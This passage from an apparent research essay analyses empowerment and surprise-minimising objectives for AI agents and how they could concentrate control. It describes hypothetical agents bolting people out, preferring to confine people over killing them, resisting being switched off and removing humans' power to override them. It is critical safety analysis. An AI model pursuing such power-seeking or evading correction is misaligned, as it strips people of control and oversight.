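| Never touches the lamp | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Flips it one time in ten | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Flips it half the time | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Always flips it | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Always turns it on | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In the first four rows, both agents lose $h(p)$ to the person's unpredictability. Both would gain 0.47 bits by locking the switch against someone who flips it one time in ten. In the last row, the person always turns the lamp on, which leaves the option-seeker with no options but is ideal for the surprise minimiser. The agents would also need different locks, because the option-seeker must still be able to use the switch, whereas the surprise minimiser could just as well break it with the lamp on.

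Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that the conflict is less deep than it looks. An agent using active inference picks the course of action $\pi$ with the lowest expected free energy, which can be written as

$$G_\pi = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(o \mid \pi)\,\|\,P(o)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid \pi)}\big[H(P(o \mid s))\big].$$

The first term, risk, measures how far the observations $o$ that the agent predicts are from the distribution $P(o)$ it prefers. The second, ambiguity, measures how uncertain its observations would be even if it knew the true state $s$. If the agent has no preference among observations, $P(o)$ is flat and the agent reduces risk by making its observations as varied as possible, so it values variety much as an option-seeker does. An agent with narrow preferences instead reduces risk by keeping its observations close to the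 few it prefers. SMiRL's preferences are narrow by design, because it favours whatever it has already seen most.

### The quiet place

A common objection to surprise minimisation is that an agent could achieve it by going somewhere quiet and staying there. If it did, people would have little to fear from it. Berseth and colleagues concede that their agent may find a trivial solution of this kind in a static environment.

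Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested the objection directly in *Information is Power*. They built a small world with two rooms, one empty and one containing moving particles. The agent could see only a small area around itself and could "tag" a particle to stop it permanently. The SMiRL agent often hid in the empty room. Another agent, rewarded for gaining information about the hidden state of the world, found the particles and watched them but left them moving. The second agent's behaviour also limits Kiefer's comparison, because it shows that an agent can gather a lot of information about the world without controlling any of it.

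Rhinehart and colleagues' own agent looked for the particles and stopped them. Its goal was to keep its beliefs about the world stable over time, including beliefs about things it couldn't see. Hiding doesn't achieve this, because the agent becomes less certain about the particles while they are out of view. A cartoon in the paper shows the agent building a fence around a goat so that it always knows roughly where the goat is. In other tests, the agent froze a bouncing box and shot approaching monsters, though it wasn't rewarded for either.

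They warn that several such robots in one place would probably learn to trap or disable each other, and that an agent around living things might learn to trap or destroy them unless it estimated that cooperating would reduce its future uncertainty more. They didn't test this, and their experiments involved simple moving objects and game monsters. But they apply the reasoning from the lamp example to a goal that a working agent already has, with the same exception for people the agent can cooperate with.

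An agent that maximised empowerment, trained in the same environments for comparison, did not control the objects. In two of the environments, it looked at them somewhat more often than a random agent did. This is some evidence against the idea that option-seekers will stop whatever moves unpredictably, but the result may only reflect a bad estimate of empowerment. Rhinehart and colleagues used a method by Zhao and colleagues, and Ji and colleagues later found that, in one of their own larger simulations, an agent using an empowerment method by Zhao and colleagues barely moved.

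Option-seekers may also settle in quiet places. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compares three kinds of agent on a five-by-five grid with a food source in each of two opposite corners. Food appeared and disappeared at random, and the agents could check for it only by standing on the spot. The active-inference agent settled near one source, where it was well fed and well informed, and it survived for a long time but explored little. The empowerment-maximising agent also stayed close to one source. A third agent, which maximised the variety of its own future actions, kept travelling between the two. When the active-inference agent's choices were made random enough to give it a lifespan comparable to the third agent's, it made 3.8 trips per thousand steps, compared with the third agent's 13.3.

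The empowerment result depends partly on how far ahead the agent looked. Its horizon was only five steps, and the other food source was eight steps away. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote didn't try a horizon of ten because it would have taken too much computation. With a longer horizon, the agent might have left its corner.

People can take reassurance from the quiet place only if one exists and stays quiet. The empty room in Rhinehart and colleagues' world had a wall that kept the particles out, and the safe room in HauntedHouse was closed to enemies from the start. A machine that needs electricity and repairs would have to secure them, and people could walk into its refuge. If it could predict people well, or trusted them, it might let them come and go. Otherwise, it would have the same reason to lock them out as it has to lock the switch.

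### Whether every ideal agent seeks empowerment

The agents described so far seek options or avoid surprise because someone gave them that goal. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue much more generally in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that an ideally intelligent agent with an ordinary reward would also maximise empowerment, and would therefore seek power for its own sake as well as to earn more reward.

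Their ideal agent is AIXI, a mathematical model proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could describe, weighs each by how well it fits what has happened so far, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real machine could do this calculation. A variant called Self-AIXI avoids exhaustive planning by learning to predict its own behaviour. Its current prediction is a policy $\zeta$. Under suitable conditions, Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as the optimal policy $\pi^*$.

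The argument also uses variational empowerment, which is an estimate of empowerment. Calculating empowerment exactly is usually impractical, so researchers train a model to guess, from an outcome, which actions led to it. The worse the guesses, the further the estimate falls below the true value. Hayashi and Takahashi write the relationship, in simplified notation, as

$$\text{variational empowerment} = \text{empowerment} - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_i\,\|\,\zeta_i)\Big].$$

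The last term adds up how far the agent's policy is from the optimal one at each step $i$, and is zero when the two match. This divergence goes to zero as the agent learns. Hayashi and Takahashi take this to mean that the agent has maximised variational empowerment, and conclude that AIXI is an empowerment maximiser.

The conclusion doesn't follow. When the divergence reaches zero, the estimate equals the true empowerment of the agent's situation, which may be large or small. Suppose the agent with the lamp has 0.53 bits of empowerment but at first estimates 0.20. Learning can raise the estimate to 0.53, but it doesn't move the agent to a room with two lamps or give it a reason to go there.

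An agent can even match the optimal policy while losing all its options. Suppose a cell gives a steady reward to whoever is inside, its door locks behind anyone who enters, and nothing outside gives any reward. Once AIXI has learned this, it goes in. Self-AIXI learns to do the same, so the divergence between its policy and the optimal one disappears, as the argument requires. Nothing either agent does now makes a difference, so their empowerment is zero.

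The equation itself also has a problem. The gap in variational empowerment compares two ways of guessing an action after seeing its outcome. Hayashi and Takahashi replace these with two policies, which choose actions before the outcome is known. A policy's probabilities need not match those of a guess made afterwards. If an agent switches a lamp on or off at random, and nothing else disturbs it, the policy gives each setting a probability of one half, but anyone who then sees the lamp on knows for certain what the agent did.

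The divergence wasn't part of Self-AIXI's original objective either. Hayashi and Takahashi add it as a penalty, and setting its weight to zero gives the original agent. They also show that the penalty vanishes as the agent learns, so it cannot drive the agent's behaviour in the long run.

Their most intuitive example compares two regions that offer the same short-term reward, one of which gives the agent more control. They say that an agent motivated only by reward might be indifferent between them, while an empowerment-seeking agent would prefer the region with more control. That is true, but the argument was supposed to show that AIXI seeks empowerment, and the example describes an agent that already does.

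AIXI might still seek power for the usual instrumental reason. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI's drive to maximise reward would arguably lead it to seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose to give it. On that account, AIXI seeks control because control protects its reward. Unlike an option-maximiser, it would give up its options and enter a locked cell if doing so brought more reward.

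## The case for restraint: having options without using them

An option-maximiser wants to have options, which is different from wanting to use them. It might gain the ability to cut off a city's electricity and never do so. On the most favourable view, such an agent would acquire many abilities without planning to use any of them.

Empowerment leaves room for this, since it measures what an agent, in the words of Salge and Polani, "may (but need not)" change.

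### The edge of a cliff

One example is an agent that wants to stand where it could jump off a cliff, so that it has the option. It doesn't jump if the fall would break it or leave it with a long climb back.

Suppose an agent on a grid has a drop on one side of its cell. In one step it can move in three safe directions, stay put or jump, so it has five possible outcomes and 2.32 bits of empowerment. If the drop were a wall, the agent would have four outcomes, or 2 bits, so being able to jump adds 0.32 bits. But jumping would break the agent and leave it with 0 bits at the bottom, so it stays at the top.

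To avoid stepping off the cliff, the agent has to know what doing so would do to it. It will also keep its distance if it might fall by accident. If the edge is so slippery that the agent falls one time in ten whatever it tries to do, its empowerment there drops to 1.92 bits. Its empowerment one cell further in is still 2.32 bits, so it moves back. Salge and Polani likewise expect noise to make the agent stay slightly further from the cliff. An option-maximiser would therefore avoid disasters it might cause by accident, as long as they were disasters for itself.

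Simulated agents do keep to a narrow range of behaviour once they are well placed. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022) compared empowerment-maximising agents with agents of their own design. In an arena of four rooms, each with food in one corner, the empowerment-maximising agent went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. When it controlled a cart with a pole on top, it kept the pole close to upright. Its path was highly predictable, and the little variation came from errors in estimating empowerment.

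### Getting to the edge

The agent has to walk to the cliff before it can stand there. That walk harms nobody, but the ability to cut off a city's electricity is harder to get. The agent might have to break into control systems, buy the company that runs the grid or win over its staff. It would be using options it already had to get more.

Salge and Polani mention earlier work in which an agent could move and place blocks in a simulated world where nobody else lived. Driven only by empowerment, it rebuilt its surroundings into structures that suited its body. We can learn little from the cliff example about how an agent would reshape an inhabited world to gain options, because the agent in that example already has a cliff within walking distance.

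The example also depends on the jump being ruinous for the agent. Suppose the agent has its own generator and can switch the city's supply off and on again. It has 1 bit of control over the supply whether the lights are on or off, so its goal makes it indifferent between cutting the electricity and leaving it on. The outcome would depend on how a programmer had told it to break ties, or on a tiny error in its estimates. An option-maximiser has a reason to hold back from using an option only when using it would leave it with fewer options.

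Salge and Polani want empowerment to guide a robot that also has a job to do, partly by helping it choose between equally good ways of doing the job. Such a robot has a reason to use its options, so the cliff example doesn't show that it would leave them unused.

### Acts that cannot be undone

Wissner-Gross had called the urge to control all possible futures a possible source of intelligence, but he later gave an argument for restraint. In Edge's *Engines Of Freedom* (2015), he calls destructive behaviour "highly unintelligent" for a machine that seeks freedom of action, because destruction is usually hard to reverse and so leaves the machine with fewer futures. He adds that such a machine should have great empathy for people, since understanding their feelings would help it with goals that need their cooperation.

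The argument for restraint works when an act would destroy the machine's own future choices. A machine that relied on a power station would have a good reason not to blow it up. But a machine can also gain from an act that somebody else cannot reverse, and it has a particular reason to prefer acts that only it can reverse.

Suppose the visitor who flips the agent's lamp one time in ten comes in every evening unless something stops them, and the agent's outcomes include whether the visitor got in. The agent could brick up the door for good, or fit a bolt that only the agent can work.

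| Door | Agent's empowerment | Can the visitor get in? |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.53 bits | Yes |
| Bricked up | 1 bit | Never |
| Bolt that only the agent can work | 1.78 bits | When the agent allows it |

With the bolt, the agent can choose between an evening alone, when it controls the lamp fully, and an evening with the visitor, when it controls the lamp less well. Together, the two sets of outcomes give $\log_2(2^{1} + 2^{0.53}) = 1.78$ bits. Bricking up the door would remove the second set, so Wissner-Gross is right that the agent would avoid the irreversible act, and it would fit the bolt instead. But concentration of control depends on whether *other people* can reverse the agent's decisions, and the visitor can't undo either the bolt or the bricks.

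An AI that maximises its future choices may keep the power to confine people but not use it for years. That restraint matters to those people, and it is the best outcome the argument from irreversibility supports. Because death is irreversible and imprisonment can be ended, the argument gives the AI a reason to prefer imprisoning people to killing them, but no reason to give up the power to imprison them.

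Wissner-Gross also returns to his earlier example of automated trading. He suggests that wealth is arguably just a measure of freedom, and that markets tend to move it from less intelligent traders to more intelligent ones. This transfer destroys nothing and removes none of the machine's future options, but it leaves other traders with less. He proposes countermeasures, including taxes on intelligence and a central way to cut AIs off from the outside world, much as exchanges halt trading in a crash.

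He also argues that even a selfish machine should treat people well, because doing so would make it more likely that it lives in a universe where superior minds treat it well. This requires the machine to take its own conduct as evidence of how unknown minds behave. The machine would also have to decide what treating people well involves, and it could treat them well while still controlling them, as good owners do with their pets. For safety, Wissner-Gross also suggests considering machines that maximise humanity's freedom instead of their own.

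### People as a source of new options

A more recent argument is that an AI that expects to exist for a long time can't know which tools, discoveries or conditions it will need, so it should avoid closing off possibilities early. People produce inventions and ideas that the AI might never have come up with alone, which gives it a reason to keep people around and let them choose what to pursue. If it forced them all in one direction, it would lose whatever they might have found in others.

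Under this argument, a capable AI has a reason to tolerate a good deal of disorder even if it doesn't care about people. Its proponents accept that the AI would have less reason to protect people if they began to close off possibilities faster than they opened them. Nobody knows how to measure possibilities on the scale of a civilisation.

An agent that maximises empowerment would also have a reason to control inventors, even though it would value their results. A new idea that the agent can use adds to its options, but unpredictable behaviour that it cannot steer only adds noise. A company can value its research laboratory highly while owning it and choosing its projects. Similarly, the AI might keep people alive and inventive while taking away their power to stop it.

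Uncertainty also gives the AI a reason to remove people's control over it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers people who can override an agent at any time and for any reason. The agent doesn't need to judge their character, only to recognise that it can't put an upper limit on the probability that they will override its goal while they keep that power. If an AI wanted to preserve people because it couldn't predict what they would discover, it would also be unable to predict when they would switch it off.

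### Options that nobody gets to use

Suppose an agent holds the only dose of a medicine, and the patient is ill but stable. While the agent keeps the dose, it can choose whether the patient recovers, which gives it 1 bit of control over the outcome. Once it gives the dose, the patient recovers whatever the agent does next, so it loses that control. An agent that valued only options would keep the dose. When the dose was about to expire, the agent would be indifferent between giving it and throwing it away, unless a healthy patient would be useful to the agent in some other way.

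The agent in this example attacks nobody and leaves its power unused, and the patient stays ill because of that restraint. The same problem would arise if the agent kept money, land or computing power that people needed. An AI could also hoard options on a person's behalf.

Unlike a machine built to fetch coffee, an option-maximiser gives something up only to gain or protect other options. For instance, it might hand something back if people would otherwise stop repairing it. In the visitor example, giving up the bolt would reduce its empowerment from 1.78 bits to 0.53, so somebody would have to offer it at least 1.25 bits in return.

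### Power without its exercise

Philosophers of power also distinguish having power from exercising it. Peter Morriss treats power in general as the capacity to bring about effects. Hayward and Lukes (2012), in *Nobody to Shoot?*, recount the three reasons Morriss gives for wanting to know who has it. People making plans need to know what they and others can do. People assigning blame need to know who could have made a difference. People judging a society want to know how far its members are free from the power of others and able to meet their own needs.

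A machine that never used its power might give people little to blame it for, but they would still have to plan around what it could do. Lukes adds that agents can have power they never exercise, and can be responsible for unintended effects and for the effects of doing nothing. On that view, the agent with the medicine is powerful because it could have acted otherwise.

Morriss also distinguishes ability, which is what someone could do in suitable circumstances, from ableness, which is what they can do in their actual circumstances. The political scientist Keith Dowding considers the distinction important for measuring people's capabilities. Empowerment is closer to ableness, since the calculation starts from the agent's present situation.

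Philip Pettit goes further and holds that someone else's power can make a person unfree even if it is never used. Pettit is the best-known modern defender of the republican theory of freedom, on which people are free only if they are not subject to another's will. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit 2024) describes a person facing several open doors and a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at will. Even if the doorkeeper never shuts one, the person can go where they like only because the doorkeeper lets them. Pettit calls this standby control, and the visitor who walks in past an unbolted door is also subject to it.

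Pettit calls this condition domination. The traditional example is a slave with a kindly master, and a modern one is an employee whose boss can fire them at will. Domination is greater when the power is lasting and when its holder could use it easily and with little risk.

An option-maximiser would want its powers to last, because a lost power is a lost option. It is less clear whether it would want powers it could use with little harm to itself, because empowerment counts a fatal jump as one full outcome, the same as a step to the side. Pettit would regard a weapon that destroyed its owner when fired as much less dominating than one its owner could fire without risk. A rise in a machine's empowerment is therefore a poor guide to how far it dominates anyone.

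The machine's own reluctance to act would not be enough to reassure republicans either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), they deny that self-regulation by the powerful reduces domination. They want external checks, and Pettit makes an exception only for inner obstacles that leave a person unable to act, as a deep neurosis might. The agent on the cliff has no such obstacle, because it stays put on the basis of a calculation and would jump if the result were different.

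Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies Pettit's test to a superintelligent AI with authority over people. Even a perfectly benevolent one would dominate them if they had no effective control over it. To the extent that central banks pass the test, they do so because legislators can change their mandates and occasionally have. A legal right to override a superintelligence would achieve little if people couldn't exercise it. Rost argues that when domination comes from a gap in ability, there is nothing for the usual republican remedy, institutional reform, to fix. Rost also notes that Pettit's theory assumes rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, so it may need new foundations to fit this case.

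Hamilton (2025) sees the same problem in much weaker systems, and argues in *Digital Domination* that advertising and social media algorithms already threaten people's freedom from unaccountable power.

### Whether only interference counts

Other philosophers hold that only interference takes freedom away. On this view, which Moen associates with Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, people are free to do something as long as nobody prevents them. The slave of a kindly master is still badly off, because masters are likely to interfere sooner or later. Goldwater explains that Carter and Kramer treat this as a fact about probabilities, not as part of what slavery means. Goldwater also defends the interference view, arguing that Pettit's supposed cases of unfreedom without interference do involve some interference.

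Critics also complain that, on the republican view, domination is almost everywhere. The view would count a gentle giant as dominating most of the people in the street because he could overpower them, and a devoted carer as dominating the person they look after because they could harm them. If Columbus had sailed along the coast of the Americas and gone home without landing, it would be odd to call this European domination, whatever he had the power to do.

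The usual republican reply is that a person may be safe from interference because their master is kind or because they have no master, and an account that looks only at the likelihood of interference can rate the two equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the further example of a colony that wins independence from an empire that neglected it, and whose new government passes more laws than the empire did. If only interference counted, the colonists would have become less free by governing themselves.

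Republican theorists can also account for the giant and the carer, because the law punishes assault and neglect, and penalties make a power harder to use. This answer helps less with a capable AI, because somebody would have to be able to impose the penalty, and the threat of it would have to deter the AI.

People can object to having a master without appealing to freedom. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, discusses the philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose ideal is that nobody should be subordinate to another individual, and who doesn't tie this ideal closely to freedom. Someone could therefore accept that an idle machine leaves people as free as before and still object to their position beneath it.

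For an option-maximiser, the two sides differ less in practice than they seem to. If only interference matters, people need to know how likely the machine is to use its powers. It is very unlikely to use one that would ruin it. But it is indifferent to using one that leaves its own options intact, so people could hardly rely on it to keep the city's electricity on. Both sides therefore have reason to worry about that power. They still disagree about the fatal jump, and about a machine whose designers have somehow made sure that it will never interfere.

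Concentrated control is defined by what an agent *can* settle and what others can no longer prevent, so the definition does not depend on which theory of freedom is correct. Proving that a machine would never use its powers would show that the concentration did less harm, but not that people had kept control.

Some harms occur only if the machine acts on people, and others require only that it has the means.

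| Harm | What it requires |
|---|---|
| People lose property or access while the machine acquires options | Use |
| The machine destroys something people need | Use |
| People go without something the machine is keeping | Possession |
| People can no longer reverse the machine's decisions | Possession |
| People obey out of fear of what the machine could do | Possession, if they know about it |
| People live at the mercy of another's will | Possession, though critics of Pettit deny that this alone makes them less free |

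Using a power even once can make people fear it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an employee who has seen the boss fire other people and does whatever the boss asks, although the boss has never threatened this employee.

### Agents that use their options

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues designed their own agent to use its options. Their maximum occupancy principle holds that an agent should follow as wide a variety of paths as it can, for as long as it can. Food and safety matter only because they let it keep moving. The agent chooses its behaviour $\pi$ to maximise

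$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Big(\alpha\, H(A \mid s_t) + \beta\, H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\Big)\right].$$

The term $H(A \mid s_t)$ measures how varied the agent's actions are in its situation at time $t$. The term $H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)$ measures how uncertain the next situation is once the agent has acted. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each term counts, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later steps count relative to earlier ones. When $\beta$ is above zero, this formula adds the uncertainty that remains after an action, whereas empowerment subtracts it.

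The resulting agents are lively. In the cart-and-pole task, the agent swung the pole from side to side, while the empowerment-maximising agent held it nearly upright. In the four rooms, the agent explored the whole arena unless food was scarce. A simulated mouse chased by a cat often teased the cat and led it round an obstacle, leaving the food unguarded. The agent in Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's experiment that kept travelling between two food sources followed the same principle.

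Such an agent can't be relied on to leave an option unused. When $\beta$ is zero and each action's result is certain, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{\gamma V(s')/\alpha}$, where $s'$ is the situation the action leads to. Actions that lead to dead ends get a low probability, but not zero. On a ridge where every cell offers four safe moves and a fatal jump, with $\alpha$ set to 1, the agent jumps about once in a million steps if $\gamma$ is 0.9 and about once in eighteen if $\gamma$ is 0.5. If switching a city's electricity on or off made no difference to the agent's own future, the agent would choose each half the time.

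Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested how the agent would treat a pet that moved at random in the same arena. The agent could press a lever in one corner to open or close a fence, which restricted the pet but not the agent. When only the variety of the agent's own actions counted, the fence was open about half the time and the pet mostly stayed on the side where it had started. When uncertainty about the next situation counted equally, the agent left the fence open almost all the time. They describe this as a basic form of altruism, since the agent gives up some variety in its own actions to let the pet roam.

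The pet benefits from being unpredictable, but the same trait makes a person an obstacle to an agent that maximises empowerment. If the pet walked the same route every day, it would add no uncertainty, and the agent would gain nothing from leaving the fence open. Without the weight on uncertainty, the agent shuts the pet in only because working the lever is one more action it can take.

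## The case for maximising people's choices instead of the machine's

The pet in the fence experiment could roam only because its wandering was useful to the agent. A designer could instead give a machine a human empowerment objective. The machine would still choose its own actions, but it would score each situation by how much people could do in it, not by how much the machine could do.

Maximising people's choices instead of the machine's reverses some of the earlier results. A machine that maximised its control of its lamp had a reason to bolt the door against a visitor. If it maximised the visitor's options instead, it would leave the door open and stay away from the switch, since random presses would make the visitor's own choice less reliable. But it might still overrule people to protect their options.

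### Human empowerment and transfer empowerment

Salge and Polani proposed three measures as a rough replacement for Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that forbid a robot to harm people and require it to obey them and protect itself. They wanted measures that a robot could calculate without understanding a word like "harm".

| Measure | Whose actions | Whose later observations | Which law it roughly replaces |
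|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | The person's | The person's | Do no harm |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | The person's | The robot's | Obey |
| Robot empowerment | The robot's | The robot's | Protect yourself |

In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's way. The robot can block the beam with its body without being hurt. Human empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past, and low when the robot stands right beside the person and gets in their way. A robot that maximised human empowerment would therefore stand in the beam, although nobody had told it that the person wanted to get through.

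The robot has this incentive only when the person is close enough to the beam to cross it within the robot's horizon. Salge and Polani accept that such a robot might stop a bullet but miss a slow harm. They draw a comparison with environmental laws, which restrict what people may do now to prevent damage later. A robot with a short horizon would count such a law only as a loss of choices.

When the robot is far away, its position makes no difference to the person's options, so human empowerment gives it no reason to come back. Transfer empowerment, which measures how much information the person's actions could pass to what the robot observes, does give it a reason. If a robot has five possible moves and reliably makes a different one for each of five gestures, the person has 2.32 bits of control over where it goes, compared with none if the robot ignores the gestures. A robot that always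 went south when the person pointed north would score just as well, and Salge and Polani expect that people could learn such responses and use them as a simple command language.

The three measures can conflict. In the simulation with the safety stop, transfer empowerment was highest in a ring around the person, where the person could stop the robot by stepping towards it. The robot's own empowerment began to fall in the same place. A strict ranking with human empowerment first wouldn't work well, because the robot could almost always find some tiny gain in human empowerment and would never get to the other two. With a weighted sum of the measures, the companion in the dungeon game first saved itself, letting the player take minor damage, and then killed the player's attackers.

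Salge and Polani suggest this might be in the player's interest, since a living companion can help later. They conjecture that a robot that plans far enough ahead would obey people and protect itself just by maximising human empowerment. If so, even a robot with no goal of its own would have a reason to avoid being switched off.

### Options as a stand-in for values

Cannell makes a much more ambitious proposal in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. People's values are hard to specify and will probably change. But whatever people come to value, they will nearly always do better with health, knowledge, wealth and time. On this view, a safe AI "simply needs to empower us" and doesn't need a detailed model of human values.

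Cannell also puts this mathematically. Let $V(w_t)$ be how much a person values the state of the world at time $t$, let $P(w_t)$ be how much power they have in it, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor. The claim is that, for a wide range of values, the plans that maximise

$$\sum_t \gamma^t P(w_t) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_t \gamma^t V(w_t)$$

become the same as $\gamma$ approaches 1, which is to say as the planner becomes more patient.

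This is plausible for the early part of a plan, when almost anyone would gather resources, but much less plausible for the rest. Someone who loves one small village will eventually settle there, and a patient person has more reason to, because they have longer to enjoy it. A plan that maximises their options would instead keep them somewhere with better transport.

A better argument starts from uncertainty about what people value. Any model of their values will contain errors, and Cannell expects these to compound as values drift. An AI that accounted for this would have to allow for a very wide range of possible future values, and keeping people's options open is a good way to serve all of them. However, this makes options valuable as a means to serving those values. Once people have said what they want, the AI is less uncertain and has less reason to keep their other options open.

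Steven Byrnes, replying to the post, doubts that an AI would pick up a robust idea of empowerment from examples. Byrnes would not know how to spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle, and suggests that people write down the formula for empowerment themselves and train the AI on it. Cannell answers that the plan was always to build empowerment into the AI's objective, as in the experiments on self-empowering agents.

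Franzmeyer and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea in 2021. As Cannell describes the work, an assistant learned to help a "leader" by maximising how many states the leader could reach, without knowing what the leader wanted. The assistant opened a door for the leader, and in a game of tag, assistants trained this way protected their leader from pursuers better than those trained by direct supervision, perhaps because the measure gave them more frequent feedback.

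In another test, the leader could earn a high reward at the end of a narrow tunnel. An assistant that looked far enough ahead got out of the way. One with a shorter horizon blocked the leader's path to preserve the leader's other choices, because the leader could reach few other cells from inside the tunnel.

### People who want to spend their options

A commenter on Cannell's post cites *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (Du and colleagues, 2020), in which an AI copilot helped a human pilot land a simulated spacecraft. The copilot's reward combined successful landing with the pilot's empowerment. When empowerment had a suitable weight, the copilot steadied the craft and made landing easier, but when the weight was too high, it overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft close to the ground has fewer places to go.

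Cannell replies that the weight was badly chosen and the game too short. A real craft would run out of fuel and crash, so over several years the pilot keeps more options open by landing. Cannell is right, but only because landing keeps the pilot alive. The commenter also mentions tourists who go down in a submarine and protesters who tie themselves to trees. These people give up options for the sake of something else, and a longer horizon wouldn't necessarily make an AI approve.

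Charlie Steiner and Byrnes object more generally that an AI that maximises people's power would have them accumulate resources and never spend them. Cannell partly agrees, but argues that most apparent spending converts one kind of power into another. Money spent on an evening with friends buys social standing, and the submarine trip buys a good story. For purer cases of spending, such as an expensive meal eaten alone, Cannell suggests giving the AI a discount factor that matches people's own, or having it learn what people value in the short term and use empowerment only for the long term.

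This is why the title includes "almost". The fix is sensible, but it brings back part of the problem that empowerment was supposed to avoid, because someone must teach the AI what people value and decide where the short term ends.

The hardest case is a person who wants to die. Cannell accepts that an AI maximising only that person's empowerment would never want them to die, but doesn't count this against the proposal. Cannell argues that any well-aligned AI would prevent suicide, since most people who consider it would choose relief from their suffering if they could get it. Another commenter answers that euthanasia is legal in several countries and sometimes morally right. An AI that maximised only human empowerment would block the choice to die whichever of them was correct.

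### Reshaping people, and gathering power first

Steiner also worries that the AI might persuade or alter people with very different desires until they all wanted only to be powerful, with no trace left of what they had wanted before.

Cannell replies that the AI has no incentive to change what people ultimately want, because it maximises their ability to get whatever that is. An AI more capable than people could also make them rich more easily by earning the money itself than by brainwashing them into earning it. And it would have to preserve a person's identity, or it would be empowering somebody else.

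The formula for empowerment supports this reply only up to a point. It measures what a person *could* do from a given state, so their desires don't affect their score today. But their desires affect what they do today, which affects how many options they have tomorrow. An AI that planned over many days would therefore do better by turning a spender into a saver. Preserving identity wouldn't rule this out, since people remain themselves when they become thriftier. Steiner argues that the AI would treat identity as a limit to work around, and change people as far as that limit allowed. Cannell expects the AI to change some aspects of people's minds eventually, and thinks such changes would probably be in their long-term interest.

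An AI with this objective might also begin by gathering power for itself, because a more powerful AI can do more for people. Cannell concedes this and adds that it would at first behave much like an AI maximising its own empowerment. People might not be able to tell the two apart from the AIs' words or actions. Cannell proposes examining AIs' internal workings and testing them in sealed simulations, where differences in behaviour could appear before they had real consequences.

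Cannell expects the altruistic AI to hand over control eventually, perhaps even giving all its computing power to people. But if people couldn't take back what it had gathered in the meantime, control would already be concentrated, whatever the AI's plans. Cannell also argues that people don't need to be able to correct an AI whose goal is right. But they would first need to be very sure the goal is right, and the lander shows how easily a reasonable-looking version of the goal can go wrong.

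### Counting the goals that people can reach

One commenter describes how an AI could score very highly on human empowerment while leaving someone helpless. The AI sits a person in front of a box that encrypts whatever they type and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Every message produces a different outcome, so the channel capacity is enormous, but the person has no idea which message produces which outcome.

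Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure that avoids this problem. It counts the goals a person could reach, given what they know and how well they choose. The machine considers a wide range of possible goals without trying to find out what anyone wants. For each goal, it predicts how the person would behave if they had it and estimates how likely they would be to succeed.

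They develop the measure further in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, where they derive much of its form from axioms. One axiom, for example, says that adding a goal nobody can reach shouldn't change a person's power. Let $C_h(g)$ be the probability that person $h$ attains goal $g$, discounted for delay. The person's power in bits is

$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g C_h(g)^{\zeta},$$

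where $\zeta$ is greater than 1 and sets how strongly the measure favours reliable success. Heitzig and Potham recommend $\zeta = 2$. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes then has 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has $\log_2(4 \times 0.5^2) = 0$ bits.

Suppose the encrypting box has 1,024 possible outcomes. Its user has 10 bits of empowerment, because in principle they could select any of them. But they reach the one they want with a probability of only 1/1,024, so their power is $\log_2(1{,}024 / 1{,}024^2) = -10$ bits, the lowest possible score.

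The measure therefore depends on the machine's model of how people think and behave. Heitzig and Potham warn that a machine might learn a convenient but inaccurate model. A machine that overestimated people's understanding of the box, for example, would wrongly count its actions as empowering them.

### Adding people together

An AI that serves many people needs some way to combine their scores. Heitzig and Potham use

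$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}.$$

People with few options add a lot to the sum, which lowers $P$, while people with many options add almost nothing. The machine therefore raises $P$ more by helping the powerless than by helping the powerful, and $\xi$ sets the strength of this preference. When planning, the machine combines the values of $P$ at different times in a way that also penalises large swings and uncertainty.

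In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham set $\xi$ to 1 to protect a person's last choice between two options. No gain for one other person, however large, can then make up for removing that choice, but gains for two other people can. Suppose three people have two options each, so the sum is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12+\tfrac12 = 1.5$. If the machine removes one person's choice and gives each of the others eight options, the sum falls to $1+\tfrac18+\tfrac18 = 1.25$, and $P$ goes up.

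The later paper proves more generally that no gains to as many as $2^{\xi}-1$ others who start with the same power can outweigh the loss of a person's last choice. To protect that choice against the combined gains of eight billion people, $\xi$ would have to be about 33. The machine's score would then depend almost entirely on whoever had the fewest options. The axioms don't determine $\xi$, so somebody has to make a moral choice about its value.

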